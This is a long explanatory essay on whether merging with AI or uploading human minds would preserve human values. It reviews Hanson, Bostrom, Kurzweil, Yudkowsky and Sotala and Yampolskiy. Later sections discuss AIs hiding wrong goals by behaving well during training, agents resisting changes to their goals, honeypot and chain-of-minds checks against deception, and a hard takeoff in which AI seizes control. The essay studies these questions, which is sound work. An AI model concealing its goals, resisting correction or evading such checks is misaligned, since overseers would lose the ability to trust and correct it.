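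This could happen quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that one upload in 1,000 is willing to copy herself at low wages, that her copies double in number every month, and that the other 999 make none. After ten months, her copies are just over half of the population, and after twenty months they are 99.9 percent. If her copies instead grew by only 10 percent a month and the others by 5 percent, hers would still become the majority in a little over twelve years. In both cases, nobody changes her mind, and every copy inherits all of its original's values.

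Reliable inheritance speeds up selection for uploads who copy themselves. Among biological humans, this selection is slow because children often drop their parents' values and generations are long. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century and are still a small minority. Upload copies would start as adults with the values of the upload they came from, so whatever led that upload to copy herself would lead them to copy themselves too.

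Hanson expects selection to favour values that bring the greatest long-term financial return, including the return on new copies. Lineages that copied themselves recklessly would eventually run out of money. The desire for children would probably be lost, since a child is a poor investment next to an adult copy who can start work immediately. Investors could speed up this selection by seeking out and lending to candidates with extreme and pliable values. Hanson adds that, if it worked, someone would probably try the equivalent of drugs or even torture to change an upload's values, rerunning the experiment from the same saved mind.

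Attitudes to death would also change. Hanson imagines a copy taking on a venture that might pay very well but will probably leave it bankrupt and evicted from its hardware. Most people would refuse. Others might regard losing the copy as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, and he expects their outlook to spread.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that uploads who accept deletion for the sake of their other copies would have an economic advantage. An employer could copy a trained worker for one afternoon's task and then delete the copy, which is much cheaper than keeping it running, but only if the worker cooperates. Shulman expects related copies to form "superorganisms", groups whose members would readily sacrifice themselves for the group. These groups might be very good at solving coordination problems, and also more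 able to override everyone else's values. A group that kept replacing its members from a saved template could prevent value drift among them, but it would be preserving the values of whoever had won the competition to be the template.

Bostrom describes how abilities might disappear when they no longer give a competitive advantage. His uploads begin by buying arithmetic from a specialist company. Later they hire one module to put their thoughts into words and another to make their personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient and are outcompeted over time. In the worst version, all that remains is a rich and complicated economy with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario the workers stay conscious, but humour, love, games and friendship give way to endless dull work, because the minds that do such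 work are the ones that get copied. Bostrom presents these scenarios as possibilities rather than predictions, to show how little reason there is to trust that evolution will go on producing things we value.

In a 1967 experiment that illustrates this mechanism, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a virus's genetic material in a test tube with everything it needed to replicate, and repeatedly moved some of the newest copies to a fresh tube. After 74 transfers, the strands had lost 83 percent of their length. They copied themselves much faster but could no longer infect anything. The result, which biologists call Spiegelman's monster, descended from the virus in an unbroken line. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) compares it to a contest between AIs, in which those that don't have to respect human life and property may defeat those that want to protect people.

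### What the selection argument assumes

Moravec came to a similar conclusion about his own mind children. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) compares an uploaded human in a market full of AIs to a deep-sea diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins. The human could save money by giving up her simulated body, and then by replacing her mental processes with programs bought from the AIs. The resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

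Moravec went further in a passage that Hanson (2000) shared with a mailing list in *Re: Moravec article available*, saying he especially liked it. Moravec writes that competition will gradually erode an ancestor's heritage until the end result is "shaped by the universe and not by ourselves". He concludes that it ultimately makes no difference whether machines carry on alone or with uploaded people. If he is right, both forms of the merger argument fail in the long run, since neither being us nor descending from us would determine what the survivors want.

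Hal Finney (2000), a programmer, replied on the same list that life on Earth adapts at very different speeds, and that some species have hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years. He is right that competition doesn't change everything. Horseshoe crabs have survived almost unchanged, but they are not among the most capable animals. The merger argument requires the most capable minds to have human values, so it would not be enough for unaltered people to survive undisturbed somewhere.

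Others have doubted that such minds would compete at all. When *Pigs in Cyberspace* was discussed at a NASA conference, the audience questioned whether beings who were practically immortal, or too intelligent for us to understand, would keep a Darwinian urge to survive and expand, according to Marc Millis's notes. Perhaps most wouldn't, but selection doesn't require most of them to keep it. In the example of the 1,000 uploads, 999 were content to stay as they were and soon mattered very little.

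They could have counted if they had made and enforced rules. If a law had allowed every upload the same number of copies, and every upload had made that many, the proportions would not have changed. Hanson accepts that governments might forbid copying, but he expects that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would allow it, and that people might copy themselves in secret. He prefers taxing uploads and their copies to banning them. His scenario also depends on laws that let lenders recover their money, for instance by refusing credit to anyone whose copy has deliberately defaulted.

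People today have some protection from these pressures because the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom (2009) gives recent growth rates of about 3 percent a year for the world economy and just over 1 percent for population. That margin lets people spend time and money on things that don't help them reproduce. The margin would disappear if a population of uploads could double in a few days, which Bostrom considers possible.

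He also considers whether play and art might survive because they are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail, and so advertise a mind's quality to others, but he doubts that anyone can rely on this. If competition leads somewhere terrible, he argues, the only remedy may be what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could change the rules about who gets to multiply. A singleton might well protect human values if it had them to begin with. People would then be safe because of a deliberately built institution rather than because of their ancestry.

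### Sharing values and accepting them

Calling future minds our descendants can mean that they will share our values, or that we should accept their values even if they differ from ours, as parents often do with grown children. Only the first claim supports the merger argument, but some of the people who speak most warmly about descendants are making the second.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson says that falling wages would not be bad for the uploads who get copied most, as they see it, because their choices show that they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one. He advises everyone else to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage" and to rely on shared laws and institutions to keep the peace. In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), he argues that people who worry about AIs with different values should worry in much the same way about their biological descendants, whose values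 would also change with time. This is a fair challenge to anyone who fears such change only in AIs. But the argument assumes that values will change, so it gives no reason to expect them to last.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is a more recent example. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he said that people should prepare for succession to AI and not resist it. He gave four reasons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, none of which concerns what the successors will want. He argued that humanity has no single authority or shared view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

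Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or to see them as alien and be horrified. If that is a choice about how to feel, calling the AIs offspring gives no information about their goals. Sutton was also wary about inheritance even between a mind and its own copies. He said an AI might send out copies to learn different things and then absorb what they had learned, but whatever it took in could change it or even take it over.

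## The charge that the argument assumes its conclusion

A mind can be the same person as a human, or descend from humans, without wanting what humans want. "It will be us" still sounds like an answer to the worry about superintelligence, perhaps because people take "us" to imply human values. Anyone who takes it that way has already assumed the merger argument's conclusion in accepting its premises. Yudkowsky, who has disagreed with Kurzweil since the early 2000s, comes close to making this charge, although the phrase "assuming the conclusion" does not seem to be his.

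### Yudkowsky's disagreements with Kurzweil

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated capability and benevolence as separate problems. He wrote that researchers want to create a mind at or above the human level, and that "beyond this lies another question", whether that mind will benefit the world. He used "Friendly AI" for systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and don't harm them, and he thought designers would have to build in this benevolence. He also traced people's stories about AIs as enemies, allies or comrades to human social instincts. Sorting minds into "us" and "them" probably draws on the same instincts, which evolved for dealing with other humans.

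Yudkowsky criticised Kurzweil in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), a post to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested that Kurzweil wanted to nudge the Singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky replied that Kurzweil "believes in the inevitability of his curves, not in activism", and that he also wants to believe in a benevolent Singularity. If someone tells Kurzweil that an action would improve the chances of a good outcome, they imply that the outcome could be bad without it. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil treats this as a weakness in his own case and argues against it.

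Two of Kurzweil's remarks particularly struck Yudkowsky. Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but said the Singularity would not begin to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. And when Yudkowsky asked why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology, Kurzweil answered that they were another reason to expect Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, to continue. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil was describing ordinary technological progress, in which industry produces superhuman minds as "safe, desirable luxuries" and those minds do little to change the process that made them.

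The post is an exasperated account of several conversations, told from one side. It came three years before Kurzweil wrote "because it will be us", and it does not discuss identity. It criticizes Kurzweil for including a good outcome in his forecast, so that nobody has to argue for it separately. This criticism fits his 2005 book less well, since he admits there that nothing gives absolute protection against strong AI.

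In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) discussed enhancing people as an alternative to building AI. He imagined a project that scans a human brain neuron by neuron and upgrades the resulting mind until it is superintelligent. He compared this to making a large aircraft by inflating a living bird to the size of a 747. He argued that by the time engineers could do it, they would have much more computing power than a brain and would have had detailed pictures of working neural circuits for years. They would also have to understand how the brain produces intelligence to upgrade the scanned mind. He argued that people with that much computing power and knowledge would probably have built an AI already.

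Sotala and Yampolskiy counter that someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to build a replica of a sturdy house than to design a new one. This is a fair reply about uploading, because copying a brain might not require a theory of how it thinks. It is less helpful for enhancement, which is more like adding ten floors to the replica and so requires understanding the design.

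Yudkowsky also asks in his chapter whether an enhanced human would stay sane. The brain did not evolve to be modified, and he expects the danger to grow as enhancements take it further from its natural design. He counts an insane superhuman as a global catastrophic risk, and remarks that "not everything that squishes is your friend". This comes closer than the 2002 post to denying the third premise, that human identity or descent brings human values. But his reason concerns how brains work, not circular reasoning, and he does not oppose enhancing people in principle.

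In early 2016 the science journalist John Horgan asked Eliezer Yudkowsky how he differed from Kurzweil, in the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Yudkowsky said he did not think merging was "a likely source for the first superhuman intelligences". He compared it to putting a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, which nobody could begin to do until a century after the first cars, and said a real car would still be faster. He also said that "outcomes are not good by default", and that making them good would take hard work that the people in a position to do it might have no immediate incentive to take on.

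Horgan later asked whether he had a chance of becoming a superintelligent cyborg, and Yudkowsky replied by asking why the question included "cyborg". Two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone, yet an added detail can make a forecast sound more likely. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of experts gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a break in diplomatic relations than another group gave to the break alone. Optimistic forecasts of merger add details in the same way. A future in which the superintelligence is a merged human with human goals is easier to picture than a future with superintelligence of some kind, but it can't be more probable.

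In 2011 Yudkowsky described his long-term goal as intelligent life that originates with humans, survives, thrives and keeps its values. If human origin guaranteed human values, he would have had no reason to list them separately. But he does not accuse merger optimists of assuming their conclusion, either here or in the other passages. That charge is a reconstruction that combines his complaint about assumed benevolence with his separation of origin from values, so it has to be judged on its own reasoning.

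### Two meanings of "us"

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes one of Kurzweil's cheerful forecasts: "We're going to be funnier, we're going to be better at music." The forecast sounds good partly because it leaves open who "we" are. He could mean that the successors to today's humans will be funnier, in which case they might amuse each other with jokes that no human would laugh at. Or he could mean that people with our sense of humour will get better at satisfying it, which assumes that our sense of humour will survive.

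The word "us" has a similar double meaning in the merger argument. It can refer to beings that are continuous with humans or descended from them, or to beings that have human values.

| | "Us" means continuous with humans, or descended from them | "Us" means having human values |
|---|---|---|
| **Premise 2: each step leaves one of us** | Fairly easy to support if the steps are small | Needs evidence that values survive each step |
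| **Premise 3: whatever is one of us has human values** | Needs evidence | True by definition |
| **The argument as a whole** | Valid, with an unsupported premise | Valid, but assumes what it should prove |

Let M stand for being one of the most capable minds, C for being continuous with humans or descended from them, and V for having human values. With the first meaning, the argument is that every M is C and every C is V, so every M is V. This is valid, but patients with frontotemporal dementia and heavily edited uploads are reasons to doubt that every C is V. With the second meaning, the argument is that every M is V and every V is V, so every M is V. This is also valid, but it can't persuade anyone, because its first premise is the conclusion.

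A careless reader can take the plausible premise from each version and reason that every M is C and every V is V, so every M is V. The conclusion doesn't follow. A single superintelligence that descended from humans and wanted only to compute more digits of pi would be consistent with both premises but would make the conclusion false.

### Which mistake each author makes

Combining the two meanings in this way is equivocation, which means relying on a word whose meaning changes partway through an argument. A simpler example is that banks lend money and rivers have banks, so rivers have something that lends money. An argument that begs the question can use its words consistently, and its conclusion can follow from its premises, but nobody who doubted the conclusion would have any reason to accept the premises. An argument can also have a gap, where a premise it needs is unsupported. Evidence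 might fill that gap, whereas an equivocation fails once someone asks what the word means.

The charge of begging the question can be too easy to make. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill complained that every syllogism begs the question, since its premises already contain its conclusion. A more useful test is whether someone could have evidence for the premise without first knowing the conclusion. A doctor can tell that this year's patient is continuous with last year's by following her from one appointment to the next, without asking what she wants. But if "us" means beings with human values, we can only tell whether a merged mind is one of us by finding out what it wants.

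A bad case can show which meaning of "us" a merger optimist has in mind. Suppose a kind woman enhances herself for forty years, never loses her memories, and ends up enjoying other people's pain. If the optimist says she is no longer one of us, he has made human values part of the definition. He then needs evidence that AI will keep those values before he can forecast that AI will be us, and the forecast was supposed to make that evidence unnecessary. If he says she is still one of us but has gone wrong, he has given up the third premise.

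Kurzweil's own use of "human" points to the second answer. He uses the word to describe where the machines come from, so the main problem with the argument that "it will reflect our values because it will be us" is that it has a gap.

Kurzweil has also said things that make the gap in his argument harder to fill. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he describes the Singularity as the point where computers "really change our view of what's important and change who we are". In a 2024 New York Times interview, quoted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI*, he says of something thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain that "we can't anticipate what it is going to do". Someone who expects both changed values and unpredictable actions needs to explain why the goals will stay human. The change in values could be growth, and unpredictable actions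 can serve familiar goals, as a chess grandmaster's moves serve the goal of winning.

The equivocation over "us" probably happens mostly among Kurzweil's readers. Experiments have found that people treat morality as part of who someone is, so "us" can suggest kindness and honesty to them even when Kurzweil has only claimed a shared origin. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* suggests seeing his career as an attempt to correct the picture of AI as an "external threat". Putting AI inside people's heads would make it less external, but would not by itself make it less of a threat.

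Minsky's line that robots will be "our children" can cause a similar confusion. Moravec's forecast that the heirs will share human goals has the same gap as Kurzweil's argument. Kurzweil may also have argued from ancestry at least once. An undated profile, *i robot*, paraphrases him as promising that superhuman computers will love and honour people because people will be their ancestors.

Neither Altman nor Musk argues that merging would preserve human values, so neither is arguing in a circle. Strictly speaking, the charge of begging the question doesn't fit any of these authors very well. It fits a defender who responds to every cruel or indifferent merged mind by saying it had stopped being human.

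### Critics who separate merging from values

Others treat merging and the preservation of human values as separate questions without accusing anyone of a fallacy. Chalmers would be willing to upload himself gradually, but he does not rely on uploading to make AI safe. According to a summary of his work, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, he recommends building appropriate values into machines and developing the first advanced ones inside virtual worlds. He proposes gradual uploading and enhancement to address a different question, how humans can find a place in the world that follows. If he thought that merging guaranteed human values, he would have had less need to recommend building values into machines.

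In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, who wrote the story of Gandhi and the series of pills, discusses people who would accept AI as humanity's successor. They include Google co-founder Larry Page, who once called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans. On whether AIs and humans will merge, Alexander answers "not by default". He points out that surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but it would be a terrible idea, and he thinks a calculator in the head is not much better than one in the hand. Real merging, he argues, would mean rewiring every section of the brain until it is "unclear in what sense it's still your brain".

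He overstates the history when he says humans have never merged with their tools. Many people have pacemakers or cochlear implants, and Parkinson's patients have had good reasons to accept electrodes in their brains. But these devices treat illness or disability, and healthy people rarely want surgery to get something a phone already gives them.

Astral Codex Ten's best argument comes from chess. For about ten years after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster and a chess program working together could beat a program alone. Now the human adds nothing. The blog suggests that there might be a similar ten-year period for AI in general, which will have ended by the time merging is possible. Some eccentric rich people may merge anyway, but this will only make them "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else".

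A merger optimist can answer that chess is a special case because both partners in a chess team want to win, so the human can contribute only skill. In a merged mind, the human part could contribute the goals, provided the machine part kept accepting them. But this answer doesn't save the first premise, since a mind that stops to consult a slow human part may lose to one that doesn't.

Alexander argues mostly against the first premise, but his closing advice also applies to the third. He writes that the kinds of AI he would trust with the future "won't appear by default", and that people should work to make AI trustworthy instead of "blithely assuming" that they will like the result.

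### Kurzweil's argument from society's values

Kurzweil has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the word "us". As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise it, he accepts that AI could be a catastrophic risk. He supports regulation and giving up some dangerous technologies, but thinks this may not be enough for AI, and that it may not yet be possible to develop a strategy that guarantees safe AI. He expects machine intelligence to become closely integrated into society, so he thinks the best protection for now is to foster good values in society, which makes the machines more likely to reflect them.

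This is a causal claim. A society's values influence the people who design, train, buy and regulate AI, and those people influence the machines. The argument isn't circular, because someone could measure a society's values first and the machines' behaviour later, and find that they didn't match. It also answers part of Yudkowsky's 2002 complaint, since it gives people something to do and allows that they may fail.

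A society's values can influence the machines it builds. A company whose customers and employees hate being lied to, for instance, has a reason to build honest products. But a machine gets its values from whatever its makers reward, which may not be what their society admires. If car dealers in a town that prizes honesty train an AI salesman by rewarding it for completed sales, it will learn whatever sells cars. The town's regard for honesty makes a difference only if it changes what the dealers reward, for example because customers sue dealers who deceive them.

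Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that good surroundings would be enough, because the values a mind can adopt depend on how it works. They give the example of psychopaths. Some research suggests that therapy doesn't reform psychopaths and may make them more dangerous by improving the social skills they use to manipulate people, though other work is more optimistic. People have long tried to instil chosen values in one another without finding a reliable method, even though they are working with human brains and can use rewards and punishments. An AI much more powerful than its teachers would have little reason to fear punishment.

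An AI with the wrong goals could also hide them by behaving well throughout its upbringing, and Sotala and Yampolskiy think it might do this far better than a human could. Teaching it more about human values would not solve this, because it could understand those values without adopting them.

A close place in society does not last forever either. In 1901, 3.25 million horses worked in Britain, ploughing fields, pulling carriages and carrying soldiers. By 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of this work, fewer than two million remained. Sotala and Yampolskiy take the example from the economic historian Gregory Clark, who notes that the horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. They use the example to argue against the hope that AIs would keep people around as trading partners. It is also a problem for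 Kurzweil, because people can shape machines through society only while they still have some power in it.

Kurzweil's argument also depends on AI developing gradually. If an AI took control of the world within a few years, which Sotala and Yampolskiy call a hard takeoff, society would have no chance to influence it gradually. Kurzweil expects steadier progress, so the protection depends on his forecast being right.

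Sotala and Yampolskiy think that even if progress is slow, some AIs may never adopt good values, whatever their surroundings, and that society would have to stop them from gaining power. Humans could not do this alone once AIs were much more capable, so they would need the help of AIs that already had the right values. The plan is therefore circular in practice, because people would have to know how to build AIs with good values before they could rely on society to restrain the others. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that it is better to focus on designing safe AIs. That seems right, though Kurzweil's advice is still worth following, because the people who choose the designs have values too.

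The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu would go further and use technology to give people better motives. They argue that people need this moral enhancement because technology keeps increasing the damage they can do. If the enhancement worked, it would strengthen the cause that Kurzweil relies on. But someone would have to decide which motives are better, and the machines might still not acquire them.

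### What the charge leaves open

A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Showing that the argument uses "us" in two senses removes one reason to expect merged minds to have human values, but it gives no reason to think they would lose them. Logic alone can't determine whether merged minds would be more likely to keep human values or lose them.

Critics therefore also have to support their own default. Yudkowsky pictures all human minds as a tiny dot in a vast space of possible minds, only a few of which would be good for people. That is a strong reason to worry about an AI designed from scratch, because it could end up almost anywhere in the space. But an upload or a lightly enhanced person starts inside the dot. Whether she stays there after a century of upgrades depends on how far each change moves her and whether anything brings her back.

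## How a merging mind could keep its values

A supporter of merging could drop the claim that human identity or descent guarantees human values, and argue that people who merge can take care to keep theirs. People would then have to make the third premise of the merger argument true, much as engineers make an aircraft safe. The premise might hold if people enhanced minds slowly and checked them often, but fail if a company rushed the work. This position is stronger than Kurzweil's because it gives people something specific to do.

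### Starting with human values

An accurate upload starts with all of a person's values, whereas engineers who design an AI from scratch must give human values to a machine that has none. If an emulation reproduces how a woman's brain responds to a crying child or a broken promise, it also reproduces her concern for children and for keeping promises.

Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Koene, who defended scan-and-copy uploading with Wiley, thinks uploading is more feasible and more reliable than trying to design a safe AGI. They add that an upload could help design other minds. An AGI could work out the upload's goals directly from its brain, and the upload could correct the AGI's mistakes about them.

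The advantage depends on how accurate the upload is. A person's motives depend on hormones and signals from the body as well as the wiring between neurons. An emulation that handled these badly might talk and remember normally but care less about other people. Its makers would probably test memory and speech first, because they are easy to test. A mind with damage like that of frontotemporal dementia could do quite well on those tests.

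Even a perfect upload starts with the values of one person, who may be vain or vindictive. Somebody would have to choose whom to upload, and would need to know the candidates well.

### Wanting to keep one's goals

A mind that starts with good values may also want to protect them. This idea, which Bostrom named goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro imagined an arsonist altering a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The altered agent would destroy books instead of collecting them, which the original agent would consider one of the worst possible outcomes.

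To refuse such a change, the agent only needs to judge it by its present goals, without feeling any attachment to itself. There are exceptions. Omohundro pointed out that an agent might want to give itself a real desire for revenge if others could see the desire and would leave the agent alone because of it.

An agent can also accept a little damage to its goals in return for much greater ability, as Gandhi did when he took the weaker pills for money. So goal-content integrity would make a merging mind careful about its goals but would not rule out every harmful change.

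The argument applies less well to people than to Omohundro's book lover. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom observed that people often seem happy to let their final values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. People also knowingly choose some changes in their values, as when they decide to have a child and expect to love it for its own sake.

People's goals also conflict. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop craving cigarettes. A father may be tired of worrying about his teenage daughter, although the worry is part of how he cares for her. If he could edit his mind, he might remove the worry on a bad night and no longer wonder the next morning where she was. Goal-content integrity would not settle which of his goals deserved protection, so he would act on whichever was strongest when he made the edit.

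Uploading could help with the first of these problems. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that researchers could record all of an upload's relevant brain activity in as much detail as they liked. With enough of this data and a good theory, the father might learn before he began editing that his worry and his affection relied on the same circuits, but no such theory exists.

He would also need to begin with the right values, because a mind that guards its goals will guard bad ones too. If his values drifted before he began protecting them, he would resist anyone who tried to restore the ones he had held as a father.

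### Changing a copy first

An upload, unlike a biological person, can try out a change on somebody else who is exactly like her. Sotala and Yampolskiy, drawing on Shulman's 2010 paper, write that uploads could experiment on copies and restore them to an unmodified state if the modifications didn't work.

Suppose Ines, the schoolteacher who cares about her children, honesty and music, has become an upload and wants a better memory. She copies her mind, gives the copy the better memory, and lets it live for a simulated year. The original Ines then watches how the copy treats her friends, asks her to judge difficult cases, and compares the answers with her own. If the copy has become colder, the original can refuse the change. The original remains available for later comparisons, unlike the living tissue in Moravec's procedure, which the surgeon destroyed after using it to check the simulation.

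Yudkowsky described a group version of this on January 9, 2026, in an online conversation with the transhumanists Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, organised by the Human+ AI Project. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) summarises his proposal as a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one member of the group, observe the changes, and carefully work up to greater intelligence. They would stop at superintelligence, or earlier if they became able to solve the alignment problem, that is, how to give an AI goals that suit people.

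Yudkowsky does not believe that anyone can do this with today's AI. He told the others that "a lot of humans start out friendly" and that people can tell whether they have succeeded in making a human smarter, but that getting a "little baby AI" to say the right things gives no assurance that it will still be on our side when it is vastly smarter. Stellar Moments takes him to mean that people could also verify whether the smarter human was still friendly, but he does not claim that in the quoted words. An intelligence test can show that someone has become smarter, but it is much harder to test whether she would still be kind if she had nothing to fear from anyone.

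The examiners would have to catch almost every damaging change. Suppose that one proposed change in ten would damage an upload's values, and that the examiners catch 95 percent of the damaging changes and approve all the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would approve 900 harmless changes and 5 damaging ones. After 100 approved changes, the chance that at least one was damaging would be about 43 percent. If they caught 99 percent, it would be about 11 percent. Without examiners, damage would be almost certain, so the tests are well worth having. The tests would also let the group reverse a mistake it noticed later.

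Those figures assume the examiners stay equally good, but each success makes their job harder. An altered upload who was much cleverer than the other ninety-nine could work out what they wanted to see. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe defences against deceptive AIs, some of which the group could borrow. For example, it could leave a tempting resource where the altered upload is forbidden to go and watch whether she takes it. They also discuss Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a chain of minds, in which people check a mind slightly above their own level, that mind checks one slightly above it, and so on. Armstrong admits the chain could break where one mind failed to understand the next. The chain also needs someone trustworthy at the bottom, and careful uploads could at least fill that position.

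The members of the group should probably be different people, because even copies of a cautious person would all overlook the same things. The group would also need firm control of the computers, because an altered upload might not agree that she had changed for the worse and might not want the others to restore her.

Her objection could be reasonable. She may be a person who has lived for a year and wants to go on living, and the examiners would be proposing to stop or overwrite her. If they did this hundreds of times, they might come to find it easy, and so their own values could drift even though nobody had edited their brains.

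### Extensions that work like a brain

People could also avoid some harmful changes by choosing carefully what they add. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that an extension with the brain's own architecture might leave a person's values intact, an idea that comes from Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola's *Coalescing Minds* (2012). *Coalescing Minds* proposed an "exocortex", an artificial addition to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that does much of our thinking. The brain would gradually learn to use the addition as though it were more of the same tissue.

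The cortex is flexible enough that a merging mind could conceivably keep its values. In experiments on newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, which then began to respond to sights. If new cortex can learn its job from the signals it receives, an exocortex might learn from the person's existing drives and attachments and come to serve them.

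*We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 LessWrong post that urges people to work on brain implants as a form of AI safety, presents a similar picture. It expresses the hope that humans might become "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a small structure deep in the brain involved in fear and other emotions, so the human part would supply the feelings and the machine part most of the thinking.

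But people can override their amygdalas. A violinist who gets frightened on stage can take a beta blocker, a drug that steadies her hands, and play anyway. She understands where her fear comes from and regards it as an obstacle. A much larger artificial cortex might understand its human part at least as well, and could quiet that part's feelings whenever they interfered with a plan.

An extension that stayed close to the brain's design would be less likely to do this, but it might not add enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect the biological part of a hybrid to limit the speed of the whole, and they think it may be difficult to find changes that would drastically improve a human brain. Someone who found her brain-like extension too slow would be tempted to connect it to a different kind of program, but she would then lose her reason to expect her values to stay the same.

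### Enhancing people before building AI

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think humanity should stop building ever more powerful AI and make some people much more intelligent, possibly by uploading them. Those people would then work on aligning a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt at its current level of ability.

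Yudkowsky and Soares give merging a smaller role than Kurzweil does. Kurzweil expects people to join the machines that industry is already building, and regards that as a large part of the protection. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced humans to exist first and to design the machines properly. They consider enhancement a better bet than the alternative but don't assume it is safe, and their plan depends on an international halt to AI development for as long as the enhancement takes.

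*An extropian festival* (Mindplex, 2026), an account by a transhumanist who watched the January conversation, reports that augmenting brains or merging with AI came up as a safer path and that Yudkowsky remained sceptical. In Stellar Moments' version, he has "some hope" for augmenting human intelligence. These views are compatible, since improving a human mind is different from connecting it to an AI that nobody understands, and he can have some hope for augmentation without predicting that it will succeed.

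Enhancement could also make things worse. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that people who are better at solving problems will find it easier to develop dangerous technologies. Some researchers who enhanced their minds to study safety might, in their first week, see a way to build a superintelligence and decide that they could be trusted with it. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that any group of uploads running much faster than everyone else would have tremendous power and need to be extremely reliable.

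### Human values in strange situations

All of this assumes that human values are good enough to be worth keeping in a mind that powerful. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI safety, questioned that assumption in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Image-recognition systems that do well on ordinary photographs can fail absurdly on pictures unlike those they learned from, and Dai sees no reason to think human values lack this weakness. An AI trying to help might give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development could not keep up and their judgments became more or less random.

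Suppose a woman believes in one person, one vote. After she uploads, she makes a million copies of herself to finish a project, and an election is coming up. She could give each copy a vote and win every future election, or deny the vote to a million people as thoughtful as she is. Her belief in equality worked well when nobody could quickly create a million voters. Now it supports either choice, and her decision may depend on which she happens to think of first. No one has changed her values, and she would pass the copying test.

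Power may also bring out motives that rarely mattered before. A manager may be patient with his staff partly because they could resign. If he became so powerful that nobody could leave him or overrule him, and he turned into a bully, it would be hard to say whether his values had changed or had only become visible. By the definition of value preservation used here, it depends on whether the earlier man would have endorsed the bullying on reflection. He might have been ashamed of it, but if not, his values survived, even though other people suffered for it.

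The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a related difficulty for Yudkowsky in the essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024). People's values differ slightly, so if small differences are as dangerous in a superintelligence as Yudkowsky fears, Carlsmith argues, a person has reason to fear a superintelligent version of her neighbour, and perhaps a future version of herself. If the superintelligent neighbour would be safe, small differences can't always be so dangerous, and an AI with roughly human values might also be less frightening.

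Defenders of uploading can reply that the neighbour's values are still much closer to hers than a random machine's would be. That is plausible, and it makes the neighbour a better choice than the machine, but not a safe one. The reply works better for a group, because people who disagree can stop one another, and anyone who needs other people's consent has to keep considering their wishes. Enhancing many different people together, at a pace that left none of them far ahead, would preserve more of the ordinary restraints on human behaviour.

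### Whether merging could come in time

The precautions described so far would all take time, and the technology for uploading is at an early stage. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 even including researchers in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. Their technical report leaves out the question of whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality.

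The largest complete wiring diagram of an adult brain published by 2025 was a fruit fly's, with about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 500 million connections between neurons. A human brain is more than a million times that volume. Besides the wiring, an emulation has to reproduce how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience. People's values presumably depend on both.

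Implants are further along, but they do much less. Neuralink put its first device into a patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. It has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads, or about one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. Kurzweil imagines nanobots in billions of places. Most of the threads slipped out of position within weeks, and the company had to adjust its software to compensate. By September 2025, Neuralink had reported twelve patients with severe paralysis, who use the implant to control a computer.

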